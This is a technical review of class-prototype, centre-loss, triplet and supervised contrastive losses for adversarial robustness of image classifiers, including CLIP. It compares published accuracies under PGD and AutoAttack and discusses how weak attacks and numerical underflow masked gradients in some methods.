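Both groups reported large gains in robustness over ordinary training, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. The table gives their own results under PGD. Mustafa and colleagues used a budget of 0.03 and 10 steps. Pang and colleagues used a budget of 8/255, with 50 steps on CIFAR-10 and 10 on CIFAR-100.

| Loss and dataset | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
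|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype conformity, CIFAR-10 | No | 90.45% | 27.2% |
| Prototype conformity, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 91.89% | 46.7% |
| Prototype conformity, CIFAR-100 | No | 71.90% | 25.9% |
| Prototype conformity, CIFAR-100 | Yes | 68.32% | 36.1% |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre, CIFAR-10 | No | 92.7% | 24.8% |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 81.8% | 55.0% |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre, CIFAR-100 | No | 71.9% | 23.4% |

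In one row, adversarial training with the prototype conformity loss raised clean accuracy by more than a point. This is surprising because adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points on CIFAR-10 for Mądry and colleagues. Mustafa and colleagues mixed clean and perturbed images, with perturbation budgets between 0.01 and 0.05, which would make any drop in clean accuracy smaller. Their perturbed training images may also not have been very hard.

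As a control, Pang and colleagues replaced the simplex with centres scattered at random on a sphere of the same radius. Accuracy under the 50-step attack fell from 24.8% to 18.4%. An older loss of theirs, which uses the simplex centres but passes the distances through a softmax, reached 9.7% accuracy. They concluded that density alone accounts for most of the robustness and that good spacing adds to it.

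#### Their checks for gradient masking

Both groups considered gradient masking. Mustafa and colleagues checked for three common signs of it and found none. Attacks with many steps lowered accuracy more than attacks with one. Attacks that used the network's own gradients were stronger than those that reused adversarial examples made for another network, which left accuracy at 76.4% for PGD. Accuracy also fell to zero as the perturbation budget grew. They then gave the attacker the class centres and maximised the sum of the cross-entropy and their own loss, which lowered accuracy only from 27.2% to 27.09%.

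The main weakness was the small number of steps. Accuracy dropped from 67.7% with one step to 27.2% with ten, and nothing in these figures shows that it would have stopped there. The conference paper also gives a step size of one tenth of the budget, so ten steps in a single direction add up to exactly the budget and leave no room to correct a wrong turn. (The journal version gives a quarter of the budget.)

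Pang and colleagues were more thorough, running attacks of up to 200 steps and finding no further drop in accuracy after 50. They also designed attacks for their own loss, because the distances to the centres decide the label. The targeted attack moves the features towards the centre of a chosen wrong class. The untargeted attack maximises the distance from the correct centre, but it can increase this distance without changing the label. For example, features that start at their own centre and move directly away from the origin get further from that centre while it remains the nearest one. The appendix also describes an attack that avoids this problem by comparing the correct centre with the nearest wrong one.

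As a last check, Pang and colleagues used SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at many randomly altered copies of the image. Accuracy under the untargeted attack was 57% with 128 copies per estimate, 41% with 4,096 and 37% with 8,192. They read this as convergence towards their PGD results and as evidence against masking, although accuracy was still falling when they stopped.

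### The re-test by Croce and Hein

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from recent leading conferences. They downloaded the original networks or obtained them from the developers where possible, and otherwise retrained them with the published code. They used the same attack settings for all 49 models without a random component: 100 steps for each run of a gradient attack, nine target classes for each targeted attack, and 5,000 queries per image for Square Attack. They attacked these models on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, whereas some of the original papers had used only part of it. Robust accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below the published figure for 13 of the 49 models, and more than 30 points below it for eight.

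Both centre losses are among those eight. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, along with those for plain adversarial training (the network of Mądry and colleagues). Each of the four attack columns gives the accuracy under one part of AutoAttack alone.

| Model | Clean | Published robust accuracy | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | Targeted FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
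| Prototype conformity | 89.16% | 32.32% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.71% | 33.91% | 0.28% |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre with adversarial training | 80.89% | 55.0% | 57.07% | 43.50% | 44.06% | 49.73% | 43.48% |
| Plain adversarial training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

Without adversarial training, the fixed-centre network had no measurable robustness at all, and the prototype conformity network kept about 28 images in 10,000.

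The prototype conformity network that Croce and Hein re-tested was probably trained on clean images alone. Their appendix lists it only as a publicly available 110-layer network, and its published figure, 32.32%, matches neither PGD result in the original paper. However, the code repository of Mustafa and colleagues reports 89.55% clean accuracy and 31.10% under PGD for the basic version of the method. These figures are close to the re-tested network's and far from the adversarially trained version's 91.89% and 46.7%. If the re-tested network was trained only on clean images, its collapse to 0.28% refutes the claim that the loss gives robustness without adversarial training, but the adversarially trained version's 46.7% remains untested.

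APGD-CE, which follows the same cross-entropy gradient as the original attack but searches more thoroughly, cut this network's accuracy to 8.16%, removing most of its apparent robustness. The main fault in the original test therefore seems to have been a weak search. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was less effective and left accuracy at 33.91%. The network therefore passed the standard check for gradient masking, which tests whether gradient-based attacks do better than gradient-free ones, even though it had almost no robustness.

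#### A gradient that rounds to zero

The fixed-centre network failed differently. APGD-CE lowered its clean accuracy by only four percentage points, while the targeted attack on logit differences reduced it to zero. Both are gradient attacks with the same budget and the same number of steps per run. An untargeted attack on logit differences left just 0.49% accuracy, so nearly all the difference comes from the loss the attacker uses, not the choice of target classes.

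This happens because the centres are so far apart. Suppose the network turns distances into probabilities by applying a softmax to −½‖f − μ_k‖², the form that Pang and colleagues give for their older loss. For a feature at its own class centre, the correct class scores 0. Every other centre is 14.9 away, so every other class scores −½ · 222, or about −111. The probability of any one wrong class is then about e^(−111), or 6 × 10^(−49). The smallest positive number in single-precision arithmetic, which neural networks typically use, is about 1.4 × 10^(−45). The computer therefore stores the wrong classes' probabilities as exactly 0 and the correct one as exactly 1. Every term in the cross-entropy gradient is then 0, so PGD, which uses the gradient's sign to choose its step, doesn't move the input.

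For a target class t, the loss in the targeted attack is

−(z_y − z_t) / ( z_(1) − ½(z_(3) + z_(4)) )

where z_(k) is the k-th largest logit. In the same example the numerator and denominator are both about 111, so raising the target's logit by one unit changes the loss by roughly 1/111. That is small, but PGD uses only the sign, and a small gradient points the way as well as a large one. With usable directions, the attack reduced accuracy to zero.

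Training with this loss therefore pushes a network towards an arrangement in which cross-entropy attacks stop working. The more tightly its features gather at the centres, the more robust it appears to these attacks. The table shows evidence of this gradient masking, since accuracy was 89.48% under the attack using the cross-entropy gradient but only 35.82% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Xu and colleagues' network with ten fixed centres at right angles, described earlier, shows the same pattern.

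This doesn't fully account for the published 31.4%, because Pang and colleagues knew that cross-entropy attacks were too weak for their loss and attacked the distances instead. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examines the loss along with other defences, nearly all of which had already been tested with attacks designed for them, and finds that those tests were insufficient. It concludes that nobody can automate such tailored attacks and that each defence needs its own. A fixed set of attacks was enough against this loss, however.

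This affects how to interpret the control with random centres. When a method's true robust accuracy is near zero, a rise from 9.7% to 18.4% to 24.8% may reflect how much each loss hinders a particular attack more than how robust each network is. Croce and Hein did not re-test those variants, so this remains a suspicion.

#### What remained with adversarial training

Only the centre-loss model trained on perturbed images held up under attack. Its accuracy was 43.48%, against 44.04% for plain adversarial training, but the two networks also differ in size. The fixed-centre network has 32 layers of ordinary width, while that of Mądry and colleagues has 34 layers that are ten times as wide. The loss might therefore have helped the smaller network nearly match the larger one.

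Two other comparisons make that less likely. Pang and colleagues adversarially trained the same 32-layer network with cross-entropy, and it kept 53.9% accuracy under their 50-step attack, against 55.0% with fixed centres, so the gain was about one point even before AutoAttack. Croce and Hein also tested an 18-layer network by Wong and colleagues, adversarially trained without a centre loss. It kept 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy was 83.34%, about two and a half points higher than the fixed-centre network's. The cleanest comparison would run AutoAttack on Pang and colleagues' own cross-entropy network, which is not among the re-tested models.

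Some masking may persist even here. The adversarially trained fixed-centre network is 13.6 points more accurate under the cross-entropy attack than under the attack on logit differences, while the gap for plain adversarial training is half a point. The same caution applies to Pang and colleagues' strongest result, at a budget of 16/255, which the re-test at 8/255 doesn't cover. One of their adversarially trained fixed-centre networks kept 45.1% accuracy at 16/255, compared with 16.0% for its cross-entropy counterpart. Doubling the budget from 8/255 lowered the fixed-centre network's accuracy by only eight points, from 53.5%, while the cross-entropy network lost 32.

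Later writing on the two methods does not discuss the re-test. The journal paper by Mustafa and colleagues repeats the three checks for gradient masking, keeps the original figures and does not cite Croce and Hein. *Max-Mahalanobis Training*, the code repository for the fixed-centre method, advertises "more robust models without hurting clean accuracy".

Most later work on prototypes still trains on perturbed images. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025), for example, updates its prototypes with clean images only, but trains the encoder on both clean and perturbed images.

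## Class prototypes inside adversarial training

Pulling features towards a class prototype helps more when it is applied to both clean and perturbed images, because the loss then penalises how far an attack moves the features as well as how widely each class spreads. However, this penalty covers only the perturbations that the training attack finds on training images.

Adversarial training with plain cross-entropy already produces robust networks, so a prototype term must improve on that baseline to be useful. Reported gains in accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 range from zero to about three percentage points.

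### Adv-DPNP

In Adv-DPNP (adversarial deep positive-negative prototypes), the method of Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues, each class has one vector c_k that serves as both its prototype and its weight vector in the head. All prototypes have length α = 40, so the class with the largest logit is also the one with the nearest prototype. The predicted probabilities are

p_k(x) = exp( c_k · f(x) / α ) / Σ_j exp( c_j · f(x) / α )

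For an image x of class y, the cross-entropy and the pull towards the prototype add up to

P(x) = −log p_y(x) + (λ₁/2) · ‖f(x) − c_y‖²

A separate term pushes each prototype away from its nearest rival. If n_k is the prototype closest to c_k and there are K classes, this term is

R = −(1/K) Σ_k Σ_d |c_{k,d} − n_{k,d}|^{1/2}

where d runs over the coordinates of the vectors. Because of the square root, the push is strongest between prototypes that nearly coincide: a coordinate gap of 0.01 produces ten times the push of a gap of 1. R acts on the prototypes alone, whereas the prototype conformity loss also pushes the features directly.

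The full loss for N images is

(1/2N) Σ_i [ P(x_i) + P(x′_i) + λ₂ · KL( p(x_i) ‖ p(x′_i) ) ] + λ₃ · R

The divergence is the one from TRADES, and it compares predictions rather than features. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are 0.1, 2 and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and 0.3, 2.4 and 3 on CIFAR-100. One training step on a batch of 128 images goes as follows:

1. PGD makes a perturbed copy x′ of each image, with 10 steps of size 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
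2. The network computes features and probabilities for both versions of each image.
3. These give P for the clean image, P for the perturbed copy and the divergence between the two predictions.
4. A search finds each prototype's nearest rival, which gives R.
5. The gradient of the full loss updates the encoder.
6. The gradients of R, the divergence and the clean P(x_i) update the prototypes. P(x′_i) has no part in this update.

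At the start of each epoch, the training program also rescales every prototype to length 40. Otherwise, R could keep lowering the loss just by lengthening the prototypes.

The rule in step 6 exists because an attack moves features towards a wrong class, and a prototype that followed them would move the same way. However, even if no gradient flows through the perturbed prediction, its value still affects where the prototypes go, because the divergence compares it with the clean prediction.

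#### Accuracy

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues trained the same 18-layer network with Adv-DPNP and four other methods. One of these is hypersphere embedding, explained below.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.78% | 48.20% | 57.91% | 24.98% |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 49.00% | 57.99% | 25.06% |
| MART | 79.60% | 48.18% | 53.64% | 25.61% |
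| Hypersphere embedding | 80.28% | 47.29% | 57.11% | 25.73% |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 49.18% | 59.77% | 25.39% |

On CIFAR-10, Adv-DPNP correctly classifies 18 more perturbed images out of 10,000 than TRADES. The sampling error of each method's robust accuracy is about half a percentage point, so the two methods are tied. On CIFAR-100, Adv-DPNP is less robust than both hypersphere embedding and MART. Its gains in clean accuracy over adversarial training are more convincing, at 0.85 points on CIFAR-10 and nearly two points on CIFAR-100.

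It is hard to say how much of that gain comes from the prototypes. Half of Adv-DPNP's classification loss comes from clean images, while standard adversarial training uses only perturbed ones, and adding clean images tends to raise clean accuracy by itself. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues don't report a control trained on the same mixture with the same divergence term but no pull or push, and they don't test the terms separately.

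The robustness looks genuine. Accuracy is 4.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD, almost exactly the same gap as for plain adversarial training. Attacking the full Adv-DPNP loss instead of the cross-entropy lowers PGD accuracy only from 53.68% to 53.39%, and going from 20 to 500 steps lowers it by less than one point. The scale of the logits helps, because single-precision arithmetic can still store the probabilities of the wrong classes. For a CIFAR-10 feature exactly at its prototype, the correct logit would be 40 and the others about −4, so each wrong class would have a probability of about 10^(−19). With the fixed centres of the Max-Mahalanobis loss, the corresponding probabilities were too small to store.

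Adv-DPNP also did better against an attack it had not trained on. Under a PGD attack that limited the sum of all pixel changes instead of the largest one, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.11%, compared with 52.39% for MART, the next best.

#### Very tidy features, little extra robustness

Adv-DPNP produces the intended geometry. On CIFAR-10, its ratio of within-class scatter to class separation is 0.059 for clean images and 0.084 under attack. The ratio under attack is about half that of adversarial training and a third that of TRADES. The angle between each prototype and its nearest neighbor averages 95.3 degrees, close to the maximum of 96.4 for ten equally spaced classes. On CIFAR-100, the ratio is 0.019 for clean images and 0.029 under attack, and the average angle is 89.9 degrees out of a possible 90.6.

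Cutting the scatter under attack to a third of TRADES's value raised robust accuracy by only 0.18 points, which suggests that compactness under attack is not what matters most. The growth in scatter under attack clearly separated ordinary networks from robust ones, but it is no better than the scatter itself at ranking the robust ones. On CIFAR-100, the growth is largest, at 1.9-fold, for hypersphere embedding, which is the most robust of the five networks.

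Another of their measures helps explain this. It divides the distance between a prototype and the nearest other prototype by the average distance from the class's features to their own prototype. For Adv-DPNP on CIFAR-10, this ratio is 1.68 on clean images and 1.62 under attack. The ratio would have to exceed 2 for the average feature to lie within half the distance between prototypes, so even this network is far from satisfying the safety condition r + s < D/2. It still labels most images correctly, because much of the distance from features to their prototype must be in directions that don't change the label. For example, a feature vector that is too short can be far from its prototype and still point in the same direction.

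### Hypersphere embedding

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, remove length from the classification altogether. They divide the features and each weight vector by their lengths, so the logit for class k becomes cos θ_k, the cosine of the angle between the two. Training then minimises the cross-entropy with a handicap on the correct class:

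−log [ e^{15(cos θ_y − 0.2)} / ( e^{15(cos θ_y − 0.2)} + Σ_{k≠y} e^{15 cos θ_k} ) ]

The scale of 15 and the margin of 0.2 are the CIFAR-10 settings. The margin applies only in training, where the correct class's cosine must lead by 0.2 to reach the loss that a tie would give without the margin.

This is also a prototype method. The squared distance between two unit vectors at angle θ is 2 − 2 cos θ, so raising the cosine for the correct class pulls the features towards that class's prototype on the unit sphere. This pull is weaker than Adv-DPNP's because the loss depends only on how much the correct class's cosine exceeds the others.

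Pang and colleagues give several reasons why this should suit adversarial training:

- Changing the length of the features can't change the label when the head adds no constants to the logits, so an attack that spends effort on length wastes it. Normalising makes the training attack concentrate on the angle. On an ordinarily trained network, two-step PGD left 50.37% accuracy without normalisation and 33.75% with it.
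- An ordinary network can keep lowering its loss on easy images by lengthening their features. A cosine can't exceed 1, so easy images soon stop contributing and the hard ones, which are mostly the perturbed ones, dominate the training.
- Perturbed features pull the correct class's weight vector towards the wrong class in both length and direction. Normalising the weights removes the fluctuation in length. (Adv-DPNP goes further by keeping perturbed images out of most of the prototype update.)

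In CIFAR-10 tests on a wide 34-layer network, hypersphere embedding raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 53.97% to 59.36%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.75% to 86.19%. Normalising only the features gave 54.46% under the same attack, and normalising only the weights gave 53.93%. Normalising both gave 58.95%, so nearly all of the measured gain depended on normalising both.

Most of that gain disappears under an attack suited to the loss. When Pang and colleagues included the scale and margin in the attacker's objective, accuracy fell to 55.25%, and to 52.54% with 500 steps. Plain adversarial training kept 51.63% under 500 steps, so the advantage fell from six points to about one. The original attack was probably weaker because it omitted the scale. Without the scale, logits lie between −1 and 1, so no wrong class can have more than e² (about 7.4) times the probability of another. The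 attack's gradient then spreads over all the wrong classes instead of concentrating on the closest one.

Under AutoAttack, the method reached 53.16% with this architecture and 53.74% with one of the same depth but twice the width, but these tests include no matching network without hypersphere embedding. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues made that comparison on a smaller network, where the method scored about a point below plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 points above it on CIFAR-100. Pang and colleagues also report a gain from 31.39% to 39.85% on full-sized ImageNet photographs under 50-step PGD, but the same kind of test overstated the gain on CIFAR-10 several times over.

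### Robust proxy learning

Both methods described so far learn their prototypes during training. In *Robust Proxy*, Lee and Ro (2023) instead use an adversarially trained network to build prototypes, which they call proxies, from images altered to be hard to attack.

1. They add noise to each channel of the last convolutional layer and find how much it tolerates before the prediction suffers. Channels that tolerate little are "non-robust".
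2. For each class, they optimise one small perturbation that, when added to images of that class, keeps the prediction correct and makes it less sensitive to the non-robust channels. This is the reverse of an attack.
3. They pick a random training image from each class, add the class's perturbation, and use the resulting features as the proxy.
4. They fine-tune the network on its usual adversarial training loss plus a term that pulls features towards their own proxy and pushes them from the others, measured by cosine. They rebuild the proxies every five epochs.

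Adding the helpful perturbations to CIFAR-10 test images before a 20-step PGD attack raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under the attack from 46.5% to 69.2%. This can't serve as a defence because choosing the right perturbation requires knowing the image's class. Lee and Ro's method uses the perturbations only to make proxies and doesn't alter test images.

Compared with plain adversarial training, proxy learning raised an 18-layer network's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 47.0% to 48.9% and its clean accuracy from 83.8% to 84.5%. Adding it to TRADES and MART raised robust accuracy by 2.8 and 2.7 points, respectively. On Tiny-ImageNet, it raised robust accuracy from 17.6% to 19.9% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. These are the largest AutoAttack gains from prototypes on small images in this group of methods.

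Lee and Ro also ran the kind of control that Adv-DPNP lacks. When they used features of ordinary images as the proxies, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 47.0%. So neither the extra training nor the pull and push is enough by itself, and robustness depends on where the prototype is.

Another control, averaging all the robust features of a class into one proxy, gave only 47.1%. This is harder to explain, because an average should represent the class better than one random image. Lee and Ro suggest that averaging yields a different representation. But they also report that the helpful perturbation makes features of the same class more alike, in which case the average should be close to any one of them. Until someone resolves this conflict, it's unclear why the method works.

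### Class names as prototypes

A prototype can also come from language. CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 400 million images and their captions, has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors in the same space. To classify an image, CLIP encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for each class and picks the phrase whose vector has the largest cosine with the image's features. The text vectors are therefore class prototypes, and adding a class requires only its name. Classifying images from a dataset that the model was not trained on is called zero-shot classification.

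CLIP has almost no robustness of its own. A method called TeCoA fine-tunes the image encoder on perturbed images and freezes the text encoder, so the prototypes can't move at all. Its loss is

−log [ exp( cos(f(x′), t_y)/τ ) / Σ_k exp( cos(f(x′), t_k)/τ ) ]

where t_k is the text vector for class k. This is hypersphere embedding with no margin and with fixed prototypes. The temperature τ comes from CLIP's original training, where it was 1/100, equivalent to a scale of 100.

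#### Prototypes that are too close together

CLIP's text vectors for class names are too close together to serve well as prototypes. In *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured an average cosine of 0.70 to 0.78 between the vectors for the CIFAR-100 class names, depending on the version of CLIP. At a cosine of 0.78, two prototypes of length 1 are 0.66 apart, less than half the 1.41 between prototypes at right angles. When Li and colleagues adversarially trained an 18-layer network to maximise the cosine between its features and these vectors, its accuracy after 200 epochs was far below that of the same network trained with evenly spaced centres.

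Their remedy is to treat the text vectors as points clustered around a pole on a sphere and stretch each point's angle from the pole by the same factor until the furthest one reaches the equator. Related names stay close, but the average cosine drops to between 0.20 and 0.25. Robust accuracy then came close to that of the evenly spaced centres, which can't be used for zero-shot classification because their positions are unrelated to what the names mean.

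#### What the class names contribute

Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, tested how much the class names help. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255 and ran AutoAttack at the same budget on 1,000 images from each dataset. The comparison includes FARE, which uses no text and keeps a perturbed image's features close to the original CLIP's features for the clean image. They then added either the class-name loss or a similar loss that uses a machine-written caption of about 50 words for each image.

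| Training target | ImageNet clean | ImageNet AutoAttack | 16 other datasets, clean | 16 other datasets, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names (TeCoA) | 63.3% | 32.8% | 43.3% | 21.8% |
| Original features (FARE) | 50.6% | 20.0% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Original features and class names | 58.0% | 26.9% | 49.7% | 23.3% |
| Original features and captions | 51.9% | 19.6% | 51.6% | 25.8% |

Adding class names to FARE raised robust accuracy by 6.9 points on ImageNet, whose class names the network had trained on, but by only 0.9 points on the other datasets. Using class names alone gave the best results on ImageNet and the worst on the other datasets. Captions added nothing to robustness on ImageNet but 3.4 points on the other datasets. With a larger version of CLIP, though, Waseda and colleagues found no robustness gain from captions over FARE.

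A likely reason is that pulling an image towards one name ignores its relation to the others. A picture of a tiger should stay fairly close to "cat" and far from "lorry", and CLIP relies on such relations to classify images from new classes. *AGFT* (Cui, Guan and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the single correct name with the original CLIP's probabilities for every name, softened to be less confident, so the loss no longer uses the true label. With a budget of 1/255, average AutoAttack accuracy over 15 datasets, including ImageNet, rose from 37.01% with TeCoA to 42.81%, and clean accuracy rose from 56.93% to 61.35%. At 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 13.22% to 21.25%. However, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by 3.4 points at the smaller budget.

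Other recent work changes the training data or limits how far the features can move. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) drops the class names and matches perturbed web images with their accompanying text. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) keeps the TeCoA loss but adds a penalty for moving away from the original features. The penalty is heaviest in the directions CLIP's text vectors move when the encoder's input changes slightly. At a budget of 2/255, this method averaged 59.60% clean accuracy over 16 datasets and 35.09% under two of AutoAttack's four attacks. TeCoA averaged 49.20% and 26.33%, and the original CLIP averaged 65.60% and 0.35%.

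## Comparing examples with one another: triplet and contrastive losses

Triplet and contrastive losses compare the images in a training batch with one another rather than with prototypes. Like centre loss, their original forms use only clean images, but the versions built for robustness add perturbed ones.

### The triplet loss

A triplet consists of an anchor x_a, a positive x_p from the same class and a negative x_n from another class. If D is a distance between feature vectors and α is a margin, the loss is

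max( 0, D(f(x_a), f(x_p)) − D(f(x_a), f(x_n)) + α )

The triplet loss is zero when the negative is at least α further from the anchor than the positive is. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) defines the distance D as one minus the absolute value of the cosine between the two feature vectors, and sets α to 0.03 on CIFAR-10. Suppose the anchor's features are 40 degrees from the positive's and 60 degrees from the negative's. The distances are 0.23 and 0.50, so the loss is zero and the triplet doesn't affect training. If the angles are 50 and 45 degrees instead, the distances are 0.36 and 0.29. The loss is then about 0.09, and training turns the anchor's features towards the positive's and away from the negative's.

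Triplet loss depends only on the difference between the two distances, so a class can stay widely spread as long as the other classes are even further away. Centre loss, by contrast, keeps pulling images together until each one sits on its class's centre.

#### Perturbing the anchor

Mao and colleagues add this loss to adversarial training. For each training image, their method works as follows:

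1. PGD perturbs the image to raise the cross-entropy. The result is the anchor, and it is the only one of the three inputs that the attack perturbs.
2. The positive is another image of the same class, chosen at random.
3. The negative comes from a random sample of training images, 500 on CIFAR-10. It is the image of another class whose features are closest to the anchor's.
4. Training minimises the cross-entropy on the anchor, plus 2 times the triplet loss, plus 0.001 times the summed lengths of the three feature vectors.

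The training program adds random noise within the budget to the positive and negative examples, so they are not quite clean. The length penalty may also guard against gradient masking from inflated logits.

The anchor appears in both distances, so a perturbation that moves its features towards another class raises the loss through both. Mao and colleagues also tried perturbing the positive instead and choosing the negative at random. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under 20-step PGD, restarted 20 times from different random starting points.

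| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.14% | 45.21% |
| Triplet loss, random negative | 81.02% | 45.55% |
| Triplet loss, perturbed positive | 86.19% | 49.15% |
| Triplet loss, perturbed anchor, nearest negative | 86.21% | 50.03% |

Choosing a close negative matters far more than choosing which image to perturb. Mao and colleagues explain that most random negatives already satisfy the margin and so contribute nothing to the loss. This can't be the full explanation, because clean accuracy with random negatives was six points lower than with plain adversarial training, and a triplet loss that had no effect would have left it unchanged.

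The size of the sample matters less. With 250 to 2,000 candidates, accuracy under a single run of 20-step PGD stayed between 50.2% and 51.2%, while the time per training step rose from 2.3 to 6.0 seconds. These differences are too small to support Mao and colleagues' conclusion that robustness peaks at 500 to 1,000 candidates, because two networks both listed with 500 candidates differed by about as much. Under the same attack, their main network scored 51.59% and the one in the comparison of sample sizes scored 50.46%.

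#### The re-test

Croce and Hein re-tested the triplet network with AutoAttack and measured a robust accuracy of 47.41%, only slightly below the published 50.03%. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell by a similar amount, to 44.04%. Square Attack left the triplet network at 56.98%, well above the 49.65% under the cross-entropy attack, so there is no sign of the masking that affected the fixed-centre network.

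The triplet loss therefore stayed 3.4 points ahead of plain adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was 0.9 points lower. The two networks have the same architecture, so this comparison is fairer than the one available for the centre losses.

Mao and colleagues' other experiments, none of which used AutoAttack, show smaller gains. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy under the restarted PGD attack rose from 19.25% to 20.47%, while clean accuracy fell from 44.77% to 40.89%. On a smaller network for CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 34.83% to 35.38%.

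*Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* (2019) combined adversarial training with a triplet loss four months before Mao and colleagues' method, although they present theirs as the first to use metric learning for adversarial robustness. Metric learning trains a network so that distances between features reflect similarity. The earlier paper compares the outputs of the last fully connected layer and measures the distance between them as the largest difference in any one coordinate.

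### The supervised contrastive loss

A triplet has one positive and one negative, so most of the batch goes unused. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compare each anchor with every other image in the batch at once. They make two randomly altered copies of each image, by cropping or recolouring for example, and the encoder turns all the copies into features. A small extra network, the projection head, maps these to shorter vectors z, scaled to length 1. For anchor i, the loss is

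L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p∈P(i)} log [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_{a∈A(i)} exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ]

Here P(i) is the set of positives, which are all the other copies in the batch with the same label, and A(i) is everything in the batch except the anchor. Because the vectors have length 1, z_i · z_a is the cosine of the angle between them. After training, Khosla and colleagues discard the projection head, freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its features.

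The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar and very similar vectors. Take an anchor with two positives, at cosines 0.9 and 0.6, and two negatives, at 0.5 and 0.1. With τ = 0.1, the calculation is:

| Compared with | Cosine | exp(cosine / 0.1) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near positive | 0.9 | 8,103 | 0.936 |
| Far positive | 0.6 | 403 | 0.047 |
| Near negative | 0.5 | 148 | 0.017 |
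| Far negative | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.0003 |

The near positive contributes −log 0.936 = 0.07 and the far positive −log 0.047 = 3.07, so the loss is their average, 1.57. The near negative has 55 times the share of the far negative, so the loss pushes it away 55 times as hard. At τ = 0.5, the ratio would be 2.2. A low temperature makes the loss concentrate on the closest negatives, an effect the triplet method needs a separate search to get. With one positive and one negative, at cosines s_p and s_n, the contrastive loss reduces to log(1 + exp((s_n − s_p)/τ)), which resembles a smoothed triplet loss.

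Raising the anchor's similarity to one positive also lowers the other positives' shares, because all the positives appear in the denominator. Khosla and colleagues' gradient formula weights each positive by its share minus 1/|P(i)|. In the example, this is 0.047 − 0.5 = −0.453 for the far positive and 0.936 − 0.5 = +0.436 for the near one. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it pulls the anchor towards the far positive and pushes it away from the near one. The loss is lowest when both positives are equally similar to the anchor and the negatives have almost no share. Each positive then has a share of one half, and the loss is log 2, or 0.69.

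Khosla and colleagues found that averaging the positives inside the logarithm lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 78.7% to 67.4%. This may be because one near positive is enough to make the average large. In the example, this loss would already be 0.71, close to its minimum, and the far positive would get a pull of 0.0008 instead of 0.453.

Khosla and colleagues designed the loss to raise ordinary accuracy, and by itself it does not protect against adversarial perturbations. In *Understanding and Achieving Efficient Robustness with Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2021) trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 with this loss and no adversarial training. The network reached 88.7% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under both PGD and AutoAttack.

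### Adversarial supervised contrastive learning

Bui and colleagues replace the randomly altered copies with adversarial ones. PGD makes one perturbed copy of each of the 128 images in a batch, giving 256 feature vectors, and each vector takes a turn as the anchor. If the anchor is a clean cat, the vectors fall into these groups:

- The perturbed copy of the same picture is a positive.
- All other cats in the batch, clean and perturbed, are positives.
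- All pictures of other classes, clean and perturbed, are negatives.

On CIFAR-10, an anchor has on average 26.4 positives and 228.6 negatives. Only one positive is the same picture as the anchor with the perturbation added or removed. The distance between these two directly measures how far an attack moves the features, but the pair makes up less than 4% of the terms in the average over positives.

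The full objective is a weighted sum of the cross-entropy on the clean and perturbed images, the contrastive loss, and the TRADES divergence between clean and perturbed predictions. The default weights are 1 for the contrastive loss and 2 for the divergence, and the temperature is 0.07. The next table shows the effect of each term for the 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255. Bui and colleagues ran 250-step PGD on the whole test set but AutoAttack on only 1,000 images.

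| Added to adversarial training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.8% | 48.1% | 36.1% |
| Contrastive loss | 80.1% | 46.5% | 34.7% |
| Divergence, weight 2 | 75.4% | 53.0% | 40.0% |
| Contrastive loss and divergence, weight 2 | 76.4% | 52.7% | 40.9% |
| Divergence, weight 3 | 73.3% | 54.4% | 42.3% |

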